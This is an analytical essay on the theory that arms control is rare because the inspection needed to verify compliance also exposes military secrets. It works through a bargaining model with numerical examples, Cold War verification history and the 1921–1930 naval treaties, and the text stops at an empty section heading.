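# The Transparency–Security Trade-off as an Explanation for Why Arms Control Is Rare

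## The puzzle of rare arms control and the proposed answer

In arms control, states that might fight each other agree to limit their weapons. An agreement can cap the number of warships, the range of missiles or the size of an army, restrict the testing of nuclear warheads, or ban a type of weapon. Few such agreements exist. For most of modern history, most states have armed as heavily as they wished and could afford. One explanation is the transparency–security trade-off, which the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) turned into a theory in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They argue that the main obstacle is monitoring. A state will not limit its own weapons unless it can see that its rival is doing the same, but the monitoring that reveals this may also reveal how to defeat the rival.

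Verification means checking whether a state is keeping an agreement. Unilateral monitoring, which includes satellite photography, spying, radio interception and reading the press, needs no help from that state. Cooperative monitoring needs its consent, as when inspectors walk through a factory, foreign aircraft fly over a base, or the government hands over lists of what it owns and where. In *Verification*, Kokeyev and Androsov (1990), two Soviet foreign ministry officials, praised satellites and similar equipment because a state can use them without prying far into its rival's military and commercial secrets. They also admitted that not every state owns such equipment and that even the best of it leaves room for disputes.

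A closed deal is an agreement that the parties check by unilateral monitoring alone. In an open deal, the monitored state also accepts cooperative monitoring.

### Why arming is a puzzle

The puzzle starts from an argument about war that the political scientist James Fearon popularized in 1995. War is expensive and usually ends in a settlement. Both sides could have signed that settlement before the fighting and kept everything the fighting destroyed, which raises the question of why they fight.

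Coe and Vaynman point out that the same holds for weapons. Suppose two states quarrel over a border province and each buys a thousand tanks. If the tanks cancel out, the border stays where it was and both states are poorer. If one side would have gained from the arms race, the other could have conceded that gain at the start, and both would have saved the price of the tanks. Either way, some bargain would leave both better off than the arms race does. Arming is more puzzling than war because wars are uncommon, while nearly every state arms nearly all the time.

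Coe and Vaynman cite the CIA's *World Factbook* figure of $2.7 trillion for the world's military spending in 2016, about 2.2% of world output. In an online appendix, they work out what else the money could buy. Lifting everyone below the World Bank's poverty line of $1.90 a day up to it would cost at most $266 billion a year. Bed nets for everyone exposed to malaria who lacks one would cost about $5 billion, and finding and treating every case of HIV about $38 billion. Even with a 50% increase in the world's research budget, the total would be under $1.2 trillion. They kept the list below half of military spending because some of that spending flows back into the civilian economy, and the comparison holds even if half of it does.

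SIPRI's *Military expenditure* (2026), a yearly survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, puts world military spending in 2025 at $2.9 trillion, or 2.5% of world output. That is the highest total the institute has recorded and the eleventh yearly rise in a row. This total is not comparable with the *Factbook*'s $2.7 trillion for 2016. SIPRI counted $2.718 trillion for 2024, which was then its own record, so the *Factbook* must have calculated its figure on some other basis. No treaty would recover the whole amount, since states keep forces for purposes other than matching a rival. But even a modest fraction of it is a lot of money to spend on an outcome that negotiators could have reached without that expense.

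### Why fear of cheating is not enough

The usual explanation for why arms control is rare is that states fear being cheated. After both sides sign an agreement, one could disarm while the other secretly builds weapons, shifting the military balance before anyone notices. Most recent theories of arming rest on some version of this fear. Earlier scholars of the security dilemma went further and argued that even two states with no real quarrel may arm, because neither can be sure that the other is harmless.

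Coe and Vaynman accept that governments routinely hide what they are building, but argue that they choose to do so. A government's willingness to fight is hard to prove because it exists only in the minds of its leaders. But a state that wants its rival to believe it has stopped making tanks can let the rival inspect its factories. With enough access, the rival would detect cheating and respond immediately, so trust would hardly matter. The fear of secret cheating therefore explains why states want inspections, but not why they so often fail to agree on them.

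The argument depends on this step, which seems right, with one reservation. Some weapons are so small, or so similar to civilian goods, that "enough access" would mean inspectors almost everywhere. Coe and Vaynman reply that even very thorough inspection usually costs little compared with an arms race or a war. If so, the cost of inspections can't explain why states refuse them.

On this account, states forgo arms control because of what inspectors would learn. If a treaty banned a certain missile, for example, inspectors might visit an air base to confirm that none was there. They would have to look inside the hangars and bunkers and drive around the perimeter. Even if they found no banned missile, they would learn where the fuel tanks stand, how thick the shelter doors are, which road the ammunition trucks use and how many of the aircraft are missing their engines. This information would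 make the base easier to bomb, even though the host had fully complied with the treaty.

The host has reason to worry even if its rival is honest. A government may sincerely want the treaty when it signs and still reconsider once it knows about the doors and the engines. A state with nothing illegal to hide can therefore have good reason to turn inspectors away, and its rival may well take the refusal as a sign of guilt.

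Any open deal must therefore meet two requirements, which Coe and Vaynman express as inequalities in a bargaining model. The transparency requirement is that monitoring reveals enough that cheating would not be worthwhile. The security requirement is that it reveals little enough that the monitoring state would still rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned. Sometimes a range of inspection schemes satisfies both. But if the least that would reassure one side is more than the other can safely show, goodwill and clever drafting cannot produce a treaty.

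### What officials in Washington and Moscow already knew

In 1951 American intelligence analysts considered a scheme under which the United States and the Soviet Union would count all their forces and weapons, including atomic ones, and let each other check the count, as a first step towards limits. They set out their analysis in a top-secret CIA paper, *Intelligence Implications of a Census and Verification of Armed Forces and Armaments*. They wanted to force as much disclosure as possible from the Soviet side while revealing as little as possible themselves, and in a passage that Coe and Vaynman reproduce, they called these aims "largely contradictory". More frequent and freer inspection would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide things, but it would also expose more American secrets.

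The analysts expected each side to pick up what they called "collateral" information, meaning facts outside the count itself: the state of the economy, the quality of the weapons, and how well the troops trained and maintained their equipment. They then tried to work out which side would gain more. They expected the Soviet Union to gain a lot from detailed inspection of atomic research. But they expected the United States to learn more about general conditions, because Soviet society was so closed that almost anything an inspector saw would be new information.

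They advised that inspectors should check numbers, types and sizes as freely as possible, but keep away from technical specifications and performance data. They also advised excluding research, manufacturing processes and the details of new weapons from the scheme altogether. The CIA accepted that these limits would reduce what the United States learned about Soviet forces, but thought they were worth it.

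The paper shows that officials weighed the trade-off in private and with some care. It does not prove that the trade-off prevented a treaty, because the same analysts had a second reason to be wary: they were convinced that the Soviet Union would sign and carry out any such agreement in bad faith.

The Soviet government had reached a similar view. When President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the two countries open their skies to each other's aircraft, it refused. According to Kokeyev and Androsov, it did so because photographs of Soviet strategic sites would have helped the United States aim its nuclear weapons. The United States had so many more of these weapons at the time that it might have destroyed the Soviet force in a first strike. The danger was the same as at the air base with the thin doors, but on a much larger scale.

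The fullest public statement came on 18 September 1959, when the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, presented his government's plan for general and complete disarmament to the UN General Assembly. Khrushchev said that his government favoured strict control of a disarmament agreement but would not accept control without disarmament, because inspectors would then be collecting intelligence. He argued that while the Cold War lasted, no state could reveal its military secrets or the organisation of its defences without harming its own security. The plan therefore called for states to abolish their armies, navies and air forces within four years. Inspection would expand as disarmament proceeded and become complete only at the end, when states would "have nothing to hide from each other".

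The logic is rather elegant. If secrets are dangerous because a rival could use them in a war, they stop mattering once the means of war are gone. The problem is that each side would be giving up its weapons during the four years when it could not yet look properly at what the other was doing. A delegate in the United Nations committee that debated the plan made nearly this point, agreeing that control required disarmament but adding that disarmament also required control. The delegate complained that the Soviet text did not specify how anyone would check each stage.

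Coe and Vaynman also cite the 1959 proposal, but the sentence they quote from it, about a "contradiction" between admitting foreign inspectors and fearing the use of what they find, is Kokeyev and Androsov's description of it three decades later. The error matters little, since Khrushchev made the same point in his speech. A bigger worry is that the speech was also propaganda, and Kokeyev and Androsov concede that both governments used the subject to make each other look bad. Still, the suspicion had some foundation, because eight years before the proposal the CIA had been working out how to arrange inspections so that the United States would learn more than it gave away.

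Western governments resisted inspection too. In March 1928 Soviet diplomats proposed on-site inspection wherever there was a well-founded suspicion of a breach, and most Western states voted the draft down the following year. Kokeyev and Androsov cite American instructions from 1926 under which the United States would not tolerate any inspection by foreign bodies.

### What the theory adds, and what it predicts

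Officials had understood the problem since 1951, and scholars had noticed that fear of espionage could hold up talks. But according to Coe and Vaynman, the scholars who noticed this treated it as a complication and put most of the blame on domestic politics, while those who built mathematical models of verification assumed that monitoring would be imperfect and asked how best to live with that. Neither group asked why states did not improve the monitoring. Coe and Vaynman make that their central question. They answer that secrecy about weapons persists because the monitoring state cannot bind itself not to exploit what it sees. They also go much further than the officials did, claiming that if inspections gave away nothing of military use, rivals could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

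The theory makes testable predictions about when rivals will agree to arms control. If a state can watch its rival well enough from outside, given how much the rival stands to gain by cheating, the two should make a closed deal. If it cannot, but the rival can admit inspectors without exposing much else, they should make an open deal. If inspectors would have to see too much, there should be no deal. By the same reasoning, Coe and Vaynman expect states to limit warships by a closed deal more easily than cyber weapons of similar military importance, because warships are huge and look little like civilian vessels, while an outsider can hardly tell cyber weapons from ordinary software.

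This explanation is hard to test because nobody can measure directly how dangerous an inspection would have been. Coe and Vaynman therefore rely on what policymakers thought at the time. This risks circularity, because once talks have failed, a historian can nearly always find some official who worried about spies. The evidence is strongest when it comes from internal papers written before anyone knew the outcome, and when the worry concerns the particular weapons and inspections on which the talks broke down.

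Coe and Vaynman test the theory on the confrontation between the United States and Iraq from 1990 to 2003, on the great powers between the world wars, and on the superpowers in the Cold War. They report that these contests make up nearly 40% of the world's arming over two hundred years, a share they computed from a historical dataset of inflation-adjusted military spending. The figure measures how much of the world's military spending took place in these rivalries, not how much the trade-off caused or how much treaties would have saved. Estimating either would require knowing which deals failed because of the trade-off and how deep each deal's cuts would have been. Even a generous Cold War treaty would have left both superpowers with enormous forces.

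Coe and Vaynman's own inference is more careful than the headline 40% figure. Because a severe trade-off sometimes arose in each of these settings, they think it is common enough to explain a substantial portion of all failures to control arms. They may be right, but the 40% does little to support this because military spending is very concentrated. By SIPRI's count, five countries accounted for 58% of it in 2025, so any study that includes the biggest spenders will cover a large share of spending but only a few rivalries. Coe and Vaynman also chose their cases for variety, not at random, so the cases are a reasonable test of whether the theory applies in different settings but a poor basis for estimating how often it applies.

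## The bargaining model, step by step

Coe and Vaynman set out their argument as a game between two states, A and B. A monitors B, which might arm. The states disagree over something they could divide, such as territory or influence, and each wants as much of it as possible. In the basic version, only B can arm, which keeps the algebra short.

### The moves and the payoffs

The game runs over an unlimited number of periods, and A moves first in each. A can either take a costly action against B, which ends the game, or offer a division of whatever is in dispute. The costly action stands for anything A might do about B's weapons, from invasion to sanctions to an arms build-up of its own. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to be open or closed to monitoring and then accepts or rejects it. Rejection also ends the game in conflict.

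If B accepts, the division holds for that period and B chooses whether to invest in weapons. The investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. When it succeeds, B is "newly armed" and A finds out at once, because B wants the weapon to count in the bargaining. When it fails, B can try again next period, but A may discover the attempt. If B is closed, A has only its own satellites and spies, and the probability of discovery is τc. If B is open, the probability is higher, τo.

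The disputed good is worth 1 per period, and both sides value a payoff next period at δ times the same payoff now, so lasting peace is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total. W denotes a side's value from conflict. The two sides' values of W always add up to less than 1/(1 − δ), because conflict destroys some of the value.

Openness can raise the chance of detection, but it can also raise A's conflict value and lower B's, and everything distinctive in the theory follows from this combination.

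As an invented example, let δ = 0.9, which makes the total 10, and let k = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, so that B needs ten attempts on average. The conflict values are then:

| B's condition when conflict starts | A's value | B's value |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, not newly armed | Wᴬ = 5 | Wᴮ = 3 |
| Open, not newly armed | Wₒᴬ = 5 or more | Wₒᴮ = 3 |
| Newly armed | Wₙᴬ = 2 | Wₙᴮ = 6 |

### Arming without a deal

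According to Proposition 1, if there is no deal, B stays closed and invests, and A either fights or puts up with it. B invests because success would raise its conflict value from 3 to 6. Even at a one-in-ten chance, discounted by a period, that is worth 0.27, and the attempt costs only 0.1. A fights if

Wᴬ + Nᴮ > 1/(1 − δ) − k/(1 − δ(1 − λ))

where Nᴮ is what B can expect without a deal, in this case 3. The left side is the least that the two sides would accept in order to stay at peace. The right side is what they have to share, which is the total minus the expected cost of B's arms programme. With these numbers the left side is 8 and the right side is 10 − 0.53 = 9.47, so A tolerates the arming. A keeps 87% of the disputed thing each period while B is still trying and 40% after B succeeds, which gives it an expected value, Nᴬ, of 6.47. It would attack only if conflict were worth more than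 that.

Coe and Vaynman point out that B keeps inspectors out because admitting them would weaken it in a conflict and bring it nothing in return. B is not trying to hide its weapons programme, since A already knows that B is arming.

### When satellites and spies are enough

The 0.53 that B spends on arming is waste, and a deal could save it. In a deal, B agrees not to arm and A agrees to give B a larger share than it would otherwise get. If A catches B cheating, or A goes back on its offer, the two return to the no-deal outcome. By Proposition 2, a closed deal exists if and only if

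δ(λ + τc(1 − λ))S ≥ δλ(Wₙᴮ − Nᴮ) − k

where S is the surplus, the 0.53 that the deal saves. The right side is B's temptation to cheat, meaning the expected gain from one secret attempt minus its cost. It comes to 0.17. The left side is the largest reward A could afford to pay for good behaviour, multiplied by the chance that cheating forfeits it. B forfeits the reward if the attempt succeeds, since A then learns of it, or if it fails and A detects it.

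Solving for the detection chance gives a transparency requirement of about 0.29. If A's unilateral monitoring gives τc = 0.1, B would cheat and no closed deal is possible. If τc = 0.35, a closed deal is possible, but only if B's share of the disputed thing is between roughly 34.6% and 35.3%. B would rather cheat if its share were smaller, and A would rather have no deal if B's share were larger.

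In general, a closed deal occurs if and only if unilateral monitoring is good enough relative to the temptation to cheat (Corollary 1). A state with an advanced nuclear industry could build a bomb quickly, so a rival would have to watch it more closely than it would watch a state new to nuclear technology. Coe and Vaynman add that a limit of a hundred warheads requires less monitoring than a limit of zero. One hidden bomb matters much less against a rival that has a hundred than against a rival that has none.

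### What an open deal requires

If unilateral monitoring falls short, B can let inspectors in. Proposition 3 attaches two conditions to such a deal. The transparency condition looks familiar:

δ(λ + τo(1 − λ))S ≥ δλ(Wₙᴮ − Pᴮ) − k

It uses the open detection chance, τo, instead of τc. Pᴬ and Pᴮ are what each side gets when A punishes B for cheating, and S is now 1/(1 − δ) − Pᴬ − Pᴮ. If A does better by going back to the no-deal outcome, Pᴬ and Pᴮ equal Nᴬ and Nᴮ. If openness has made attacking B more attractive than that, A attacks, and they equal Wₒᴬ and Wₒᴮ.

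The security condition is

1 + δWₒᴬ − k + δ(λWₙᴮ + (1 − λ)Nᴮ) ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Each side can abandon an open deal. A can attack or start arming while what its inspectors have learned is still useful. B can expel the inspectors and then arm openly. The condition requires that the deal be able to give both sides at least what they would get by leaving. In the example, B would get 3.19 by leaving, so the deal can give A at most 6.81 of the 10. If A's conflict value under openness is higher than that, no division will keep both sides in the deal.

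Now suppose that openness reveals nothing of military use, so Wₒᴬ stays at 5. By Corollary 2, a deal then always exists and monitoring never has to be perfect, however much B would gain by arming. This is because, with perfect monitoring, A is no worse off trying the deal than going without one. If B cheats, it arms at the same speed as it would have without a deal, and A still knows about it and responds no more slowly, so B gets no head start. If the deal holds, it saves the cost of the weapons. If the value of being newly armed rises from 6 to 9, nearly the whole total, the transparency requirement rises from 0.29 to about 0.77, which B can still meet by opening up further.

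The corollary depends on Coe and Vaynman's assumption that each period is short, so that B can achieve little before A's next report arrives. If λ doubles to 0.2 with everything else unchanged, no deal works in the example even at τo = 1, because one period's head start is worth too much. If inspectors then report ten times as often, with the other quantities scaled to match, a deal becomes possible again at a detection chance of about 0.1 per report. The phrase "however strong the temptation" is therefore correct for a prize of any size, but it is correct for fast arming only if reports and responses can be faster still.

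Corollary 3 covers the case in which openness does help A in a conflict. If a closed deal is out of reach, an open deal occurs if and only if the trade-off is not too severe, meaning that the openness needed for transparency is no greater than the most that security allows. For example, if τc = 0.1 and A's conflict value under openness is 5 + 2(τo − 0.1), that value reaches 6.8 at full openness, just under the limit of 6.81, and every level of openness from 0.29 to 1 supports a deal. If the value is instead 5 + 12(τo − 0.1), capped at 6.9 so that conflict still destroys something, it passes the limit when τo is about 0.25. The least openness that would reassure A is then more than B can risk, so no level of openness supports a deal.

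Both sides are worse off as a result. In the severe case, B does not want to cheat under a well-monitored deal, and A would like the savings, but A cannot commit to not using what its inspectors learn. If it could, openness would not harm B, B would be as open as necessary, and Corollary 2 would apply.

### How exposure can deter cheating

Corollary 3 treats the transparency and security requirements as separate thresholds, but they are separate only while attacking an open B is worth less to A than the 6.47 it gets without a deal. Above that value, A would punish cheating by attacking, which changes the transparency condition too. The security condition also starts to bind in this range, so the two requirements are not independent where both matter.

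Three cases show the effect. In each, openness raises A's conflict value to 6.8, just inside the security limit.

| τo | B's conflict value when open | Temptation to cheat | Expected penalty for cheating | Deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.06 | No |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.35 | Yes |
| 0.50 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.10 | No |

The top row is the severe case from before. In the middle row, openness also hurts B, cutting its conflict value from 3 to 2, and a deal becomes possible even at a detection chance below 0.29. If A catches B cheating while inspectors are in the country, A will attack while B is exposed, and B fears this more than losing a small reward. In the bottom row, there is no deal even though both thresholds are satisfied, with openness of 0.5 well above 0.29 and A's value below 6.81. A demands so much to stay in the deal that B is left with almost nothing to lose.

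Building a treaty on the middle row would be unwise. Keeping that deal is worth at most about 0.01 more to A than attacking, on a scale of ten, and no government can estimate its prospects in a war that precisely. But the row shows that more exposure does not always make agreement harder. In the model, openness makes deals fail by improving the monitor's prospects, while damage to the host's prospects can help sustain a deal, provided the security condition still holds.

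### When both sides can arm

Real arms races usually have two runners. In their appendix Coe and Vaynman let both states arm and monitor, and the condition for a closed deal becomes

δS ≥ Tᴬ/(λᴬ + τᴬ(1 − λᴬ)) + Tᴮ/(λᴮ + τᴮ(1 − λᴮ))

where T is each side's temptation to cheat and τ is the chance that the other side detects it. Each fraction is the reward that would keep one side honest, so it grows with the temptation and shrinks as detection improves. A single surplus has to pay for both rewards. A state that is hard to watch therefore uses up savings that might have gone to its rival.

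The results for open deals also apply here. A deal exists if the trade-off is mild for both sides, but not if it is too severe for either side.

In the model, making inspection mutual does little to reduce the security risk, even though each side learns about the other. A state planning to attack can first expel the foreign inspectors and then strike while its rival is still exposed, so each side has to judge the deal by how it would fare if it alone were open to inspection.

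### What makes the trade-off severe

In the example, severity was just the difference between a 2 and a 12, but in practice it depends partly on the weapon. If an item is small, looks civilian and could be produced quickly at many sites, inspectors must visit more places, more often and at closer range to have the same chance of detection. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making fissile material, the uranium or plutonium used in bombs, with a ban on turning that material into bombs. The ban on assembly would need far more intrusive inspection. Reactors and enrichment plants are few, large and slow, while bomb assembly is a small job that could be done on many military bases, and tests of the explosives involved look like ordinary weapons testing. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe split this part of the problem into distinguishability (how easily one can tell military from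 civilian uses) and integration (how widely armed forces and industry use the technology).

Severity also depends on what else is at the site. If the relevant plants are run by private firms that have nothing to do with defence, an inspector sees little that would help in a war. If the army runs them, the inspector may learn how good its troops and equipment are. If the service that guards the ruler runs them, the inspector may learn how to get past the guards.

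The risk from inspections also depends on the society around the site, so two states could sign the same treaty, with the same inspection rules, and face very different risks. Inspectors add little to what a rival knows about a state where a free press already reports on the economy and the armed forces. In a closed state, they might learn about shortages, corruption or discontent among officers, which the government may want to hide from its own people as much as from foreigners.

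### Four ways to make deals easier

Coe and Vaynman name three things that should ease the trade-off. One is a third-party monitor, which would go everywhere and report only whether the state was complying. In principle this removes the trade-off, but both sides have to trust the monitor. A might fear that it would keep quiet about violations, and B might fear that A's spies would infiltrate it, as American intelligence reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq. A third party therefore replaces one commitment problem with another, which helps only if the new one is easier to solve.

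Another is better sensors. If satellites or other equipment raise τc above 0.29, the deal in the example needs no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman conjecture that better sensors explain why most arms agreements date from the second half of the twentieth century. Sensors can also replace human inspectors within an open deal. Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, propose verifying nuclear agreements by what they call cooperative technical means.

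Daley (2026), writing about limits on AI in *Proving the Negative*, describes a drawback of better equipment. Analysis that finds a violation in the data a state hands over can also find the state's secrets, and a rival can store the data and analyse it again years later with better tools. In the model, progress raises both τo and Wₒᴬ. This matters less for unilateral sensors such as satellites, which photograph a base with or without a treaty, so signing exposes nothing new to them.

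The third is openness in general. Two rivals with open societies can each see much of what the other is doing, so they should find it easier to reach deals than two closed ones. This prediction is worth testing, but it is of limited use as a remedy, since no government is likely to free its press to get an arms control agreement.

The model implies that making cheating less rewarding also lowers the transparency an agreement requires. OTA's *Verification Technologies* (1990), a study by the US Congress's technology advisers of a planned treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, suggests deploying mobile missiles that could survive a large first strike, so that a few hidden Soviet missiles would gain Moscow less. In the model, if being newly armed is worth 5 to B instead of 6, the transparency requirement falls from 0.29 to about 0.08, and A's unilateral monitoring, at 0.1, is good enough. But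 mobile missiles are much harder to count than missiles in silos, so a state that protects itself this way makes its own compliance harder to check.

### How well the assumptions hold

The model treats monitoring as free because it costs little compared with an arms race. The best figures come from 1990, when the United States was negotiating or ratifying five agreements with the Soviet Union and others. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) estimated that inspections and compliance would cost the United States $0.6 billion to $3.0 billion up front and $0.2 billion to $0.7 billion a year after that. The office expected the treaties to save at least $9 billion a year eventually, although they might cost more than they saved in the first year or two.

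Those totals support the assumption, but almost all of the savings came from two treaties, one on long-range nuclear weapons and one on conventional forces in Europe. The other three, on nuclear tests and chemical weapons, would together save about $200 million a year and cost $65 million to $170 million a year to monitor and carry out. Inspection costs can therefore use up much of the surplus from a narrow agreement. These figures also exclude satellites. One of the best would cost perhaps $1.5 billion, though the Congressional Budget Office thought the treaties were unlikely to lead to many extra ones.

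Today's largest inspection system costs little compared with armies. IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) assigns €171.4 million of the International Atomic Energy Agency's regular budget to nuclear verification in 2026, less than 0.01 percent of world military spending. However, most of this money pays for checks at civilian nuclear plants, where the trade-off is already mild. The assumption seems safe for big treaties but doubtful for small ones.

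False alarms are a harder problem. In the model, A may miss cheating but never sees cheating that isn't there. Coe and Vaynman write that a modest rate of false alarms would not qualitatively change the results, and that a higher rate makes deals harder to sustain. That seems right, but it overlooks that B never cheats in a working deal, so every alarm would be false, and A would still have to punish some of them to keep the threat believable.

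O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, shows that improving a verification system need not make its evidence clearer. For a given rate of cheating, an alarm from a more reliable system is more likely to be real. But a more reliable system also deters cheating, which makes any given alarm less likely to be real. If a weak system catches half of all cheating, raises a false alarm 5% of the time, and faces a rival that cheats 20% of the time, about 71% of its alarms are genuine. If a strong system catches 90%, raises a false alarm 2% of the time, and cuts cheating to 1%, only about 31% of its alarms are genuine. A government that insists on unambiguous evidence may therefore reject the better system.

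Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, drops the assumption that a state knows its treaty partner's incentives. The partner might violate regardless, comply regardless, or be deterred by the risk of detection. The best alarm threshold depends on how likely the state thinks each type is, and under some of these beliefs the best policy is not to verify at all.

The model also assumes that disclosure never helps the monitored state. Coe and Vaynman defend this assumption by arguing that a state would reveal anything helpful with or without a treaty. There is good evidence that states do reveal secrets on purpose. Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states show off hidden capabilities for political gain, and do so more readily when the rival may be unable to find a countermeasure. Holmes (2020), reviewing that work in *Article Review 145*, adds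 that a state can advertise what a weapon does while keeping its technical details secret. This fits the defence fairly well. But a rival might believe in some strengths only after its own inspectors have seen them. A state with such strengths might gain from inspection, and the model would then overstate that state's reasons to refuse.

The last assumption is that each state acts as a single actor whose interests both sides know. Daley recalls the early 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban, when Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government would accept, not calculations of what seismographs could do. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests. A domestic opponent who wants no treaty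 can keep raising the transparency requirement, which makes inspections more intrusive and increases the other side's fear of spying.

Vaynman (2026) also considers domestic politics. *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that they become more likely when unrest or a change of leader makes a rival's intentions harder to read. A state that is 90% sure its rival would cheat won't bother to negotiate. If a new government in the rival state moves that figure towards 50%, a closely monitored deal may be worth the risk, even though the weapons, secrets and sensors are the same as before. The model with fixed numbers can show whether a bargain is possible between two given states, but it can't produce this shift, so much of the timing must depend on factors outside it.

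The model also simplifies the haggling by having A make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Coe and Vaynman note that their results depend only on whether a surplus exists, not on who gets it. But when a closed deal works only if B's share falls between 34.6% and 35.3%, two governments holding out for better terms could easily miss that range. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* traces this conflict between the shared gains from a deal and each side's wish for the best possible one back to the strategist Thomas Schelling. The conflict can keep rivals from negotiating even before the question of inspections comes up.

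## Warships but not armies or aircraft, 1921–1934

Between the two world wars, the leading military powers tried to limit their navies, armies and air forces. They succeeded only with navies, at conferences in Washington in 1921–22 and London in 1930. Talks on armies and aircraft kept failing, most publicly at the disarmament conference that the League of Nations opened in Geneva in 1932. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to monitoring. A government could count its rivals' battleships from outside, but to tell reservists from civilians, or future bombers from airliners, it had to send in inspectors whom the rival had reason to keep out.

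### The naval limits

The Washington treaty bound the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. It dealt mainly with capital ships, meaning warships other than aircraft carriers that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried guns above 8 inches in calibre. The text, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), gave each navy a ceiling on total tonnage:

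| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

For capital ships, this is a ratio of 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.67 : 1.67. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun above 16 inches, and with a few listed exceptions nobody could start building one for ten years. The United States, Britain and Japan also had to dispose of their surplus ships. Within six months of the treaty taking effect, they had to remove each ship's guns, ammunition and wireless sets, and either its side armour or its engines. They then had until eighteen months after the treaty took effect to sink it, break it up or turn it into a target.

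Other warships could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns above 8 inches, but a navy could have any number of them. The London treaty also capped the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines for Britain, the United States and Japan. It limited submarines to 2,000 tons and 5.1-inch guns, though each party could have three larger ones (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). Neither treaty provided for inspectors.

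### Why battleships needed no inspectors

Battleships were enormous, took years to finish, and were usually built on open slipways. Coe and Vaynman quote three governments that thought new warships would be hard to hide. The British Admiralty expected in 1921 to hear "from one source or another" if anybody started a battleship or a submarine. The French thought it hard to lay down a ship "without the world knowing it", and American officials also considered capital ships easy to count. In 1932, after ten years under the treaty, the Admiralty called inspection "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of ships or the size of their guns. This opinion is weaker evidence than the remarks from 1921, because the same memorandum argued that inspectors would be dangerous to Britain.

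Warships were also slow to build, so a rival that spotted a new keel had years to respond. A state that cheated therefore gained little from starting in secret, which made the condition for a closed deal easy to meet.

Tonnage was harder to check. The treaty counted "standard displacement", the weight of a ship fully manned and armed but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. An outsider could see only how deep a ship floated, which depended partly on how much fuel was aboard. A battleship 600 feet long and 100 feet wide settles roughly a foot deeper for every 1,200 tons added, so a spy who misjudged the depth by a foot could not have told a 35,000-ton ship from a 36,000-ton one.

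Some builders took advantage of this. Italy's Zara-class cruisers, nominally at the 10,000-ton limit, displaced more than 11,000 tons. Routine spying had not settled the ships' true tonnage, and the British learned of the excess by chance when the *Gorizia* put into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936. But the excess was modest, and the Admiralty had judged in 1932 that a large excess would be noticeable without inspection and that a small one would hardly matter.

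The Washington treaty required each power to tell the others when it laid the keel of a replacement ship, and to state the ship's displacement, length, beam and draught. These declarations were a form of cooperative monitoring, so Coe and Vaynman are not quite right that the two treaties had no provision for it. The declarations revealed little, since a rival could see most of this information anyway, and they gave spies a stated figure to check. The treaty was nearly a closed deal, with the declarations as its small open part.

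The theory has more trouble explaining another clause, in which the United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to build new bases or strengthen coast defences on many of their Pacific islands, including the Philippines, Hong Kong and Formosa. A gun battery on a remote island is much easier to hide than a battleship, yet this limit also came without inspectors. Perhaps passing ships and local informants provided enough information, or perhaps a few hidden guns would not have changed much. The governments may also have tolerated more doubt than the theory allows. Coe and Vaynman do not discuss the clause.

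Visibility alone did not produce a deal. In 1922 foreign navies could also watch cruisers and destroyers being built, but the Washington conference set no limit on their numbers. According to the official report of New Zealand's delegate, reproduced by the online archive Papers Past, Britain wanted to abolish submarines, and when the others refused, it would accept no limit on the vessels it used to hunt them. In the First World War, the nine or ten German submarines near its coasts at any one time had tied up at least three thousand British craft. Eight years after the Washington conference, in London, the three largest navies limited all these types. Spying on shipyards had changed little by then, so governments must have changed their minds about what they needed.

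### Conscripts and airliners

Armies posed a different problem because a soldier out of uniform looks like a civilian. Conscription gave a country millions of trained men it could recall within days. British officials noted in 1921 that the German staff could keep planning for large formations as long as Germany had men of military age. They made a similar point about France, where conscription would supply the air force with "ready-made mechanics of highest quality" in an emergency. The number of men in barracks would therefore be a poor measure of the army a country could field.

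The difficulty was also political, because France did not want its reserves limited, however well others could count them. British Cabinet minutes from the late 1920s, transcribed by HKInTexts, show that ministers were ready to let France leave trained reserves out of any land agreement if it accepted a British proposal on navies. The largest part of the French army would then have been exempt from limits, whatever inspectors saw.

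Aircraft were hard to limit because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and an air force could use the airliners themselves. British officials wrote of the "narrow line between commercial and military aviation". The Washington conference referred the question to a committee of experts, which found it impossible to recommend how many military aeroplanes a nation should have, according to *Air Forces*, a December 1921 press report in Papers Past. New Zealand's delegate regretted this because the treaty restricted battleships but left aircraft, their most dangerous future enemy, unrestricted.

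Coe and Vaynman mention that banning civilian versions too would get around the problem. If all motor vehicles were banned, a rival would not need inspectors to tell an army lorry from a farmer's. But such a ban would also have wrecked a large part of the civilian economy, and their model has no term for that damage.

The conversion problem also existed at sea, because a navy can arm a merchant ship. The Washington treaty forbade peacetime preparations for this, except stiffening decks to carry guns of up to 6 inches. An armed merchant ship was no match for a battleship, so conversion mattered less at sea than in the air. *Dual Use Deception* also rates battleships as easy to distinguish from cargo vessels, though Vaynman and Volpe add that inspecting shipyards could expose other ships.

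### Inspectors in Germany

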